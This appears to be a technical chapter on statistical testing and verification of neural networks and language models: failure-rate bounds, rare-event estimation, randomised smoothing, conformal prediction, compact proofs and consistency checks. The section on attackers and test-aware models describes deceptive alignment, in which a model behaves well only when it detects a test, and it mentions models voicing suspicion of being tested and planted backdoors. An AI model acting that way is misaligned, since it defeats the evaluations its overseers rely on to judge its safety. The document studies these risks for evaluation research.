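Human drivers meet such standards. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe, treating each mile as a test. By the zero-failure bound, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 percent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

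Assuming no deaths in 275 million miles is optimistic, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring such a fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would require observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars, and a safer fleet would have to drive even farther to have as many deaths.

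Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the software matches the human rate of reported injuries. A developer can therefore have good evidence about injuries long before it has useful statistical evidence about deaths. All these figures hold only if the software stays the same throughout.

### When use differs from the tests

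Bensalem and colleagues define the failure rate as a sum over all possible inputs,

p = Σ F(x) · D(x),

where F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise, and D(x) is the frequency of x in use. This D is the deployment distribution, which safety engineers call the operational profile. The same model has a different failure rate for every D. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

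The sum also shows that if D changes but no input becomes more than c times as frequent as it was in the tests, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of c. This is reassuring when the shift is small, but c can be large. The network s, which equals h except for a spike around x = 1.5, fails on one input in 2,000 when inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2. If users send only inputs within 0.001 of 1.5, those inputs become 2,000 times as frequent, and s fails every time.

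For language models, a shift can be as slight as a change in prompt format. Levy and Perl cite a finding that leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent when researchers changed a prompt's format but not its meaning. A limit measured with one format may therefore not hold for another.

### Dependent tests and wrong labels

Tests are not independent if one failure makes others likely. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of each of 100 questions, and the model always gets either all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong. The 1,000 tests contain only 100 independent results. If all pass, the bound is 3 percent, not the 0.3 percent that the formula gives for n = 1,000.

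The formula also takes every judgement of an answer as correct. If the labels contain errors, a test measures how often the model disagrees with them, and the real failure rate can be higher:

share of wrong answers ≤ share that differ from the labels + share of wrong labels.

Auditors found that 10.5 percent of the labels in the document benchmark were wrong, so a model with a perfect score on it could be wrong 10.5 percent of the time. Running more tests shrinks only the first term on the right.

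Judging answers carefully is slow, and *Science of Safe AI* lists the manual effort of labelling among the main weaknesses of testing. At one minute per answer, a person would need 500 hours to judge 30,000 answers and about 25,000 working years to judge three billion.

### Changing the model and reusing the tests

A bound applies only to the version of the model that produced the answers. A model that picks its words at random can still count as fixed, as long as its weights and settings stay the same. After retraining, the bound no longer applies, even if the purpose was to fix a failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it can make the program. The tester can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time.

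Developers who reuse a test set to choose between models break another premise. Suppose they train 100 versions, each of which fails on 1.5 percent of inputs, and run all of them on the same 300 tests. A given version passes every test with a probability of only 1.1 percent. If the versions fail on unrelated inputs, however, there is about a two in three chance that at least one of the 100 passes. The developers would pick it and report a failure rate of at most 1 percent, which is false. To allow for the selection, they can divide the permitted 5 percent error by the number of versions:

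1 − (0.05/100)^(1/300) ≈ 2.5 percent.

This correction works only if the number of versions is known. When developers repeatedly adjust a model in response to its test results, nobody knows how many alternatives they have tried, so a fresh set of tests is safer.

### Attackers and models that recognise a test

An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them from D. Somebody who discovers the spike in s can send x = 1.5 every time, so the failure rate of one in 2,000 does not measure the harm they can do. A bound from random tests applies to ordinary users. Assessing the risk from attackers requires a proof, or at least a determined search for failures.

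A model's own behavior can also make test results a poor guide to use. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is. Such a model would pass every test, however many the tester ran. In the sum above, inputs that look like real use have a frequency of zero in the tests, so no factor c limits the damage.

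Developers and evaluators have reported outputs in which models stated that they suspected they were being tested, which is a sign that models can recognise tests. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in use, but testers can no longer assume this on the grounds that the model cannot tell the difference.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every input that might occur in use at least a tiny probability. The failure would then have a tiny probability too, so the tester would need a way to estimate probabilities far below 1/n. The definition of failure would also have to be strict enough that a well-behaved model could not meet it by accident.

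### Failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling draws more tests from the regions where failures are likely and then corrects for having done so. If the tester draws inputs with frequency Q(x) instead of D(x), the failure rate is

p = average over x drawn from Q of F(x) · D(x)/Q(x).

Suppose someone testing the earlier claim that h(x) ≤ 0.999 suspects that violations occur near the peak, and draws 1,000 inputs evenly between −0.01 and 0.01. About 100 of them violate the claim. This range is 1/200 as wide as the original one, so each violation is weighted by 1/200, and the estimated violation rate over the original range is 0.1 × 1/200, or one in 2,000. This matches the true rate, and the estimate's typical error is about 10 percent. The same number of tests spread over the original range would usually have found no violations.

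The method depends on the tester knowing where errors are likely. If the tester used the same Q to count the wrong answers of s, whose errors are all near 1.5, the estimate would be zero.

Wu and Hilton tried this on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of certain kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments, and the rare event was that the model gave its highest score to one particular token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then tested each estimation method on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, allowing only 65,536 runs per token. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually not produce such a token even once.

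Two of the methods use importance sampling. They use the model's gradients, which show how changing an input token would change the score, to move towards inputs that produce the target token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) instead records the model's internal values just before the output for many random inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n records into n² artificial ones, some of which may produce the target token even if none of the random inputs did. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

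Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates overall. Wu and Hilton still expect it to fail in some cases, such as a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Their experiments cover only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens are independent, while the failures people worry about usually involve long answers or sequences of actions.

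Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their own method, GA-AMLS, divides one rare event into several more common ones. For h, the steps might be:

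| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| h exceeds 0.9 | 1/20 |
| h exceeds 0.99, given that it exceeds 0.9 | 1/10 |
| h exceeds 0.999, given that it exceeds 0.99 | 1/10 |

The product is 1/2,000. At each step, the program discards the samples below the new level, copies the others and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below that level. GA-AMLS does this with the model's internal values. It must assume a shape for their distribution, and a poor fit can lead to large underestimates.

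The better method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS did better than QLD or about as well. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also describe work closer to real use, in which Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They sample whole answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight them.

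### Forecasting from a small evaluation

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extrapolation to estimate how often rare failures occur. A prompt that produces no harmful answer on one attempt may still produce one if it is tried 10,000 times. They call the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Even if 1,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of only 0.001, trying each once gives a 63 percent chance of at least one harmful answer.

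Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

with constants C and k that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation. The left side then shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. As an illustration, suppose that Q(100) is 0.0001 and Q(1,000) is 0.001. The left side falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more steps bring it to 3.9, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 0.02, or one harmful answer in 50 attempts.

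Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with generated prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, were too low 72 percent of the time.

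The forecast is useful for deciding where to test further, but it is not a confidence bound. It is determined by only ten data points, and nobody has checked the trend at the scale of billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues also assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, though they note that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

### A statistical certificate for regulators

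To check the limit on failures that they want regulators to set, Levy and Perl propose two existing tools. RoMA measures how a network responds to random changes around one input:

1. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, none of which differs from the original by more than ε.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest score of any wrong class.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if they do not, tries to rescale them so that they do.
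4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong class would score above a chosen threshold.

The fourth step lets RoMA estimate a small probability of error even if no altered copy caused one. A second tool, gRoMA, applies RoMA to many inputs of one category, such as pictures of pedestrians, and averages the results. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average.

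The evidence for RoMA is good at moderate probabilities. Levy and Perl report that its estimates were off by less than 1 percent on small ACAS Xu networks, where an exact count was possible. For a language model with random typing errors, the scores failed the normality check, but RoMA still estimated a robustness of 94.44 percent against a true value of 94.61 percent. Levy and Perl concede that there is no formal guarantee in such cases. They hope that methods such as conformal prediction, which do not assume a normal distribution, will extend certification to more models.

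None of this supports the limit in their main example, an emergency braking system that may fail once in a billion hours. An error of a fraction of a percent is enormous compared with one in a billion, and a sample that looks normal in the middle reveals little about so remote a part of the curve. Hoeffding's inequality makes the problem worse. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, it requires

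ln(100) / (2 · (10^−9)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18 pictures,

compared with 4.6 billion for the zero-failure bound. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but they do not give this number, and they report no measurements from a braking system.

The example also compares a probability per picture with a limit per hour. At ten pictures a second, a limit of one failure in a billion hours allows only about one failure in 36 trillion pictures. gRoMA also starts only from pictures that the network classifies correctly, so missing a pedestrian in the original picture does not count as a failure. The certificate therefore concerns robustness to random changes, and it explicitly excludes attackers. It lapses when the developer materially updates the model or when conditions on the road change.

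A regulator who would accept a looser limit does not need these assumptions. Showing at most one failure in 10,000 with the zero-failure bound requires about 30,000 independent, correctly judged tests. These must be drawn from actual driving conditions, without excluding the pictures that the network gets wrong.

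## Guarantees that combine proof and sampling

Random tests do not account for attackers who choose their inputs deliberately, and proofs are infeasible for most large networks. Some methods combine sampling and proof. They use samples to estimate a quantity that is too hard to compute, then apply a theorem to turn the estimate into a claim about many inputs. Other methods prove a network's average accuracy, which testers normally estimate from samples.

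### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with one whose robustness is easier to prove. Let f be any image classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to every pixel of a picture x and returns the class that f is most likely to give the noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + noise) = c).

The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the following. If f gives class A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above ½, then g returns A for every picture within a straight-line distance of

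R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

To see why, suppose an attacker shifts the picture by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The attacker gains most if f gives wrong answers everywhere beyond a flat boundary that lies straight ahead. Because a share p of the original cloud was on the near side, the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. The shift brings it closer by d, so the probability of A falls to

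Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This probability is above ½ as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, shows that no other f with the same p is worse. Nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p alone, since f might have this flat boundary.

The theorem assumes nothing about f and needs only p, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues therefore run f on 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class, and then on 100,000 new copies to find a lower limit for p, by the same reasoning as the Clopper–Pearson interval. Using new copies avoids choosing the class and testing it on the same data. If all 100,000 fall into one class, then at an error level of 0.001

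p ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, so R ≈ 3.8σ.

No picture can get a larger radius from this many copies, even if f gives the same answer to every possible picture. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

The method was the first certified defence to work on full-size photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The table gives results for 500 test photographs.

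| Radius | σ | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each. More noise makes larger radii possible but also makes the pictures harder to recognise.

The guarantee applies to g, not f. Suppose f labels numbers within 0.001 of 1.5 as B and all others as A. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of 1.5 gets the label B only about 0.16 percent of the time, so g(1.5) is A, and the theorem certifies that answer within a radius of about 1.47. But f(1.5) is still B, so the certificate for g does not protect someone who deploys f.

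Whoever deploys g has to sample again for every prediction. With 100 noisy copies, this took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture, and the program returned no answer for 12 percent of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it returned no answer for 1 percent. An attacker can make this happen more often by moving a picture to where f's answers are almost evenly split. Each certificate has a probability of at most 0.1 percent of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures, so on average up to ten certificates could be false.

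### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the network unchanged and puts a margin around its output. Suppose a network estimates tomorrow's temperature, and each example's score is the absolute difference between the estimate and the true value. The method sorts the scores of 99 calibration examples that were not used in training. For a target error of 10 percent, it uses the 90th smallest score as the margin t. For a new input, it reports the range within t of the network's estimate, which contains the true temperature with a probability of at least 90 percent.

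This works if the 99 calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and in 90 of those ranks it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. With n calibration scores and a target error α, the threshold is the calibration score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

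Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if the network was trained on the calibration examples, because their scores will tend to be too small. It also fails if the inputs the network receives in use come from a different distribution than the calibration examples.

The 90 percent coverage is an average over inputs. If one day in ten is stormy, the range could be wrong on every stormy day and still be right 90 percent of the time. The coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 99 examples, the true coverage typically differs from 90 percent by about three percentage points.

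The guarantee from the verifier NNV therefore has two levels. As Tumlin and colleagues describe, NNV trains a simpler surrogate model to imitate the network and runs both on random inputs from the region being checked. The score is the difference between their outputs, so calibration needs no labels. NNV then enlarges the surrogate's set of outputs by the calibrated threshold and checks whether the result touches the forbidden region. If it does not, the network meets the specification on at least 99.9 percent of inputs drawn in the same way, with 99.9 percent confidence in the calibration.

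This takes 9,230 calibration samples. The number is the smallest that works if the threshold is the second-largest score. With the largest score as the threshold, 6,905 would do, by the same formula as for tests without a failure:

0.999^6,905 ≤ 0.001.

Tumlin and colleagues tried the method on three randomly chosen properties of TinyYOLO, a network that locates objects in pictures. The method reported all three as verified, in about two minutes each. Its running time depends on the network's speed and number of outputs, but not on how many of the network's units are unsettled.

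Such a verdict is weaker than a proof because the enlarged set may leave out some outputs. For example, the claim that h(x) ≤ 0.999 is false for one input in 2,000. A set that leaves out every violating output can still cover the other 99.95 percent of inputs. It would therefore be correct to report that the claim holds with 99.9 percent coverage, even though an attacker could violate it by sending x = 0.

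Both NNV and n2v, its new open-source successor in Python, offer this mode, and both took part in the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues list no separate score for probabilistic verdicts, so a tool that reports one as "verified" earns the same points as it would for a proof. Another entrant, SobolBox, estimates the output range using samples and an optimiser. It can then report a property as verified without stating any coverage, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

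### Sampled bounds inside a verifier

Sampling can also supply the lower and upper limits on each ReLU's input that a linear relaxation needs. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, present PT-LiRPA, which estimates these limits instead of proving them:

1. It runs the network on many random inputs from the region.
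2. It records the smallest and largest input that each unit receives.
3. It widens each range by a margin that depends on the gaps between the most extreme values.
4. It computes the relaxation from these ranges in the usual way.

Their worked example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, and one output.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | −33 | 18.9 |
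| Interval arithmetic | −56 | 32 |
| CROWN | −42 | 24.3 |
| CROWN with sampled ranges (10,000 samples) | −34.91 | 24.3 |

The lower bound improves greatly, but two of the sampled ranges are too narrow even with the margin. At the corner where the inputs are 2 and 3, one unit in the first layer receives 7 and one in the second layer receives 20, above the estimated maximums of 6.99 and 19.92. The final bounds are still valid because the relaxation is loose enough elsewhere to compensate for these errors.

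With more inputs, random samples can miss the extremes by much more. For example, if a unit adds up 3,072 pixel values and each can change by up to ε, the sum can change by up to 3,072ε. Under random changes, however, the sum's standard deviation is only 32ε, and the largest change in 350,000 samples will usually be about 150ε. The margin has to cover the difference. It is calculated using extreme value theory, on the assumption that the sampled values near the end of the range follow a particular kind of distribution.

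In return, the verifier settles more questions and often takes less time. Marzari and colleagues added the method to α,β-CROWN and ran it on four sets of competition questions:

| Benchmark | Unanswered before | Unanswered with sampling | Total time before | Total time with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, Property 3 | 0 of 45 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 0 of 32 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |
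| CIFAR-10 with changes in lighting | 2 of 72 | 0 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 6 of 24 | 0 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

All eight new answers were "robust". That is plausible, but no sound verifier has confirmed them here, so they may include false ones.

The researchers also measured how large a change to a picture each method could certify, using ten pictures per network. With sampling, the average was 1.6 to 3.6 times that of plain CROWN and 1.4 to 1.9 times that of newer versions of CROWN. Randomised smoothing certified larger changes on one of the seven networks, but only for a smoothed version of that network.

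Marzari and colleagues give the confidence in the whole result as 1 − 2mp, where m is the number of units and p is the permitted probability of error at each end of a unit's range. With 1,024 units, 99 percent confidence requires a p of about 0.000005. But in their experiment on a network with layers of 1,024 units, the sampled bounds became looser than those of α-CROWN once p fell below 0.005. In another experiment, they set p to 0.01 and described the result as 99 percent certain. The reported gains seem hard to reconcile with 99 percent confidence in the whole network.

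Branch and bound adds to the problem because the verifier draws new samples for every subregion, and the formula does not account for the number of subregions. If each of 100 subregions has a 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error can be as high as 100 percent.

The method can also be used without the assumption about extremes and without the margin. This gives a weaker guarantee, that the bounds hold for a stated share of the region, such as 99.9 percent. Like a conformal guarantee, it does not protect against an attacker who searches for inputs in the remaining 0.1 percent.

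### Proofs of average accuracy

Running a network on every input in a finite set proves its accuracy there, but takes a long time if the set is large. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all for comparison.

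The researchers first worked out how the models do the task. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, almost regardless of the order of the list, and copies what it attends to. If a list contains 60 and 59 and otherwise only small numbers, 60 gets about 77 percent of the attention and 59 about 23 percent.

This structure makes it possible to skip most lists. The attention layer outputs a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. A mixed list is therefore never harder for the model than the hardest of certain simpler lists, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the model is right on all of those, it is right on the mixed list too. The proof has to cover on the order of 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴ lists, and computing shared parts only once saves further work.

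Still shorter proofs do not check every combination of three numbers. They treat attention as depending only on the size of a number, and assume the worst case for whatever this simplification leaves out.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the attention pattern | about 2 million | 70.2% |

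Understanding the mechanism made the proof millions of times shorter but the bound looser. Without a trick for adding two varying quantities, the bound in the last row would fall to 34.9 percent. For proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter in models whose attention fitted the simple description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations of how a network works, since a good explanation should give a tight bound that takes little computation.

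The short proofs are modest as evidence of accuracy alone. A model that is right 99.92 percent of the time passes all of 300 random tests about four times in five, and a tester could then conclude with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 percent. The proof's upper bound on the error rate is certain but looser, at 4.7 percent.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is small approximation errors without any pattern. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately, each approximation was good. But the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so its bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy it proved was too low to be useful.

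Researchers also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a second model that describes the activity in many layers of a network with one shared list of features. The proof bounds the difference between the real activity and this description, layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error in the layer.

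K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, so early errors can grow from layer to layer, as they do in interval arithmetic. The bound is informative for a single layer without attention, but it is still too loose to be informative for a full language model.

Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same unit. To reduce this overlap, the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on it. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30 to 80 percent, while the error in describing the activity grew by only 20 percent. This solves part of the problem, but the multiplication by K remains.

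### Estimating an average from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about errors with assumptions about what is typical. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks of fully connected layers. The method calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input.

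For the tent function h, the calculation is exact. Suppose that x follows a standard normal distribution with density φ. The average of ReLU(x + c) is then c·Φ(c) + φ(c). Adding up the three units with their coefficients gives

average of h = Φ(1) − Φ(−1) + 2φ(1) − 2φ(0) ≈ 0.3687.

An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.003.

In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers no longer follow a normal distribution. The method describes these inputs by their cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the averages and the covariances (which measure how values vary together). Higher cumulants measure how far the distribution is from normal. The program updates the cumulants at each layer and leaves out those above a chosen order, so the result is an approximation.

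For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the computation the method requires grows like n, the width of the network, while the computation sampling requires grows like n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU.

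The result limits the squared error averaged over networks with random weights. It does not give a confidence bound for any particular network, and the estimate for one network can be much worse than the average. Training also gives weights a structure that random ones lack, and the average does not cover such structure, including planted weaknesses such as the backdoors described earlier.

### The four guarantees compared

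The table states what each guarantee covers when its assumptions hold.

| Method | What the proof contributes | What the samples contribute | Final statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | A radius that follows from p | A lower limit for p at one input x | With 99.9% confidence, the smoothed classifier g gives the same class to every input within R of x |
| Conformal prediction in NNV | A check that the enlarged output set avoids the forbidden region | The size of the margin around the surrogate | With 99.9% confidence, the original network meets the specification on at least 99.9% of inputs drawn like the calibration inputs |
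| PT-LiRPA with margins | Bounds on the output that follow from the units' ranges | The ranges and their margins | With confidence 1 − 2mp, before any splitting into subregions, the bounds hold for the original network on every input in the region |
| Compact proof of accuracy | A lower bound b on accuracy | Nothing | The original network is right on at least a share b of all inputs, weighted by a stated distribution |

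## Consistency of a single model with itself

Most answers a language model gives in use have neither a proof nor a label to check them against, but anyone can still run the model again and compare its answers. There are three common ways to do this.

| Comparison | Example | A consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Ask for the capital of Australia ten times | Gives the same answer every time |
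| Transformed input | Ask once more in different words | Gives the same answer to both wordings |
| Logic | Ask whether Canberra is the capital, then whether it is not | Accepts exactly one of the two claims |

A model can be consistent in one of these ways but not in the others. The tent network h passes any test of repeated sampling because it always returns the same output for the same input. A language model can fail such a test because the program that runs it usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that the model computes.

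### Why a contradiction proves an error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form of a consistency rule. Let x₁, …, xₙ be inputs and y₁, …, yₙ their right answers, which nobody needs to know. The rule is

if P(x₁, …, xₙ), then Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

P is a relation between the inputs, and Q is a relation that must hold between the right answers whenever the inputs satisfy P. So if the inputs satisfy P but the model's outputs violate Q, at least one of those outputs is wrong.

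The tent function is symmetric, so the right answers for x and −x are equal. The network r(x) = ReLU(x+1) returns 0 for −1 and 2 for 1, so at least one of these outputs is wrong. We can tell this without knowing the tent's height at either point, but we can't tell from symmetry alone which output is wrong. A network can pass this check and still be incorrect. One that always returns 0 satisfies the symmetry rule everywhere but is wrong for every x between −1 and 1.

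*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this to pairs of claims where exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72".

| Accepts "smaller" | Accepts "larger" | Consistent | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | No |

A checker who knows no arithmetic can tell that the last two rows contain an error but cannot tell the first two apart. Gorbett and colleagues call the second row a flip, and they also use such pairs to find errors that two models share. They note that a system trained to treat opposite claims consistently rarely contradicts itself, so almost all its remaining errors are flips. Proposals such as *Position* (2026) argue for training language models directly for consistency, often without ground truth. Such training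 may improve a model, but a drop in contradictions afterwards is poor evidence that errors have dropped as much.

### Checking models that outplay their judges

Chess engines play far better than any human, so people can rarely tell whether an engine has evaluated a position correctly. But even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions must have the same value. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, whose evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They used 200,000 artificial positions for the first row below and 400,000 positions from real games for the other rows.

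| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Differs by more than 0.05 | Differs by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

If two positions have the same true value and a model's evaluations of them differ by 0.5, at least one evaluation is off by at least 0.25. In one position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

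Large failures were rare. A search program that bred new positions from the worst ones found up to nine times as many of them as random sampling did. Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven.

The paper's other tests used models that were not stronger than people, on questions whose answers nobody could check. GPT-4 forecast future events, and for 10.9 percent of questions, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to a number that differed from 1 by more than 0.2. A prompt that made the model consider both questions together cut this to 2.9 percent, but with that prompt, strong disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. GPT-3.5 decided on bail for 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it changed a refusal into an approval when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record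 worse. These models are now several generations old, but the method doesn't depend on the model. Fluri and colleagues caution that a model that passes such checks may still have errors that the checks missed.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers had used the same idea for decades under the name metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in a 1998 report that later appeared online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The tester takes a test that a program has apparently passed, changes the input in a way whose effect on the output is known, and runs the program again. For example, a program that squares numbers must return the same result for x and −x. Terragni notes that a tester can use one such relation to check any number of generated inputs without labels.

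The relation is exact for numbers, so every violation is an error, but relations between texts are less reliable. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* collected 191 relations from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. The models violated the relation in 18 percent of cases on average. In a sample that the researchers examined, only 62 percent of the violations were real errors. Some of the others occurred because the altered text no longer meant the same thing, as when a program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", and some because the program that compared the answers counted two acceptable answers as a violation.

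The study used labelled questions, so one can also calculate how much a passed test reveals about the original answer.

| Task | Original answer differs from label, test passed | Original answer differs from label, test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 28% | 32% |
| Answering questions | 24% | 25% |
| Naming the relation between two things | 86% | 88% |
| Judging sentiment | 18% | 19% |

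(These figures are calculated from rounded shares in the paper. The third row is high partly because many relations have several right names and the label gives only one.) Within each task, an answer that passed was hardly more likely to match its label than one that failed. A model that misunderstands a question often misunderstands its paraphrase in the same way, and a test can fail because the model got only the altered input wrong. These tests are an easy way to find inputs worth examining, but a pass is very weak evidence that the original answer is right.

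### Voting among repeated answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned repeated sampling into a way of choosing an answer:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step before answering.
2. Sample several complete responses at random.
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times and get Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The method returns Canberra, the most common answer. The model's self-consistency on that question is the share of answers that match the returned one, here 0.6.

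The method is based on the idea that different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different answers. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that self-consistency was highly correlated with accuracy and suggested using it as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

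Newer models gain less from repeated sampling on such problems. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled Gemini 2.5 Pro 15 times on a set of mathematics problems, and accuracy rose from 98 to 99.6 percent at about 15 times the cost. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 20 samples added 0.4 percentage points, or one more correct answer out of 250, on questions that require combining several documents. Loo had another model choose among the responses instead of counting votes, so the result is only indirect evidence about voting.

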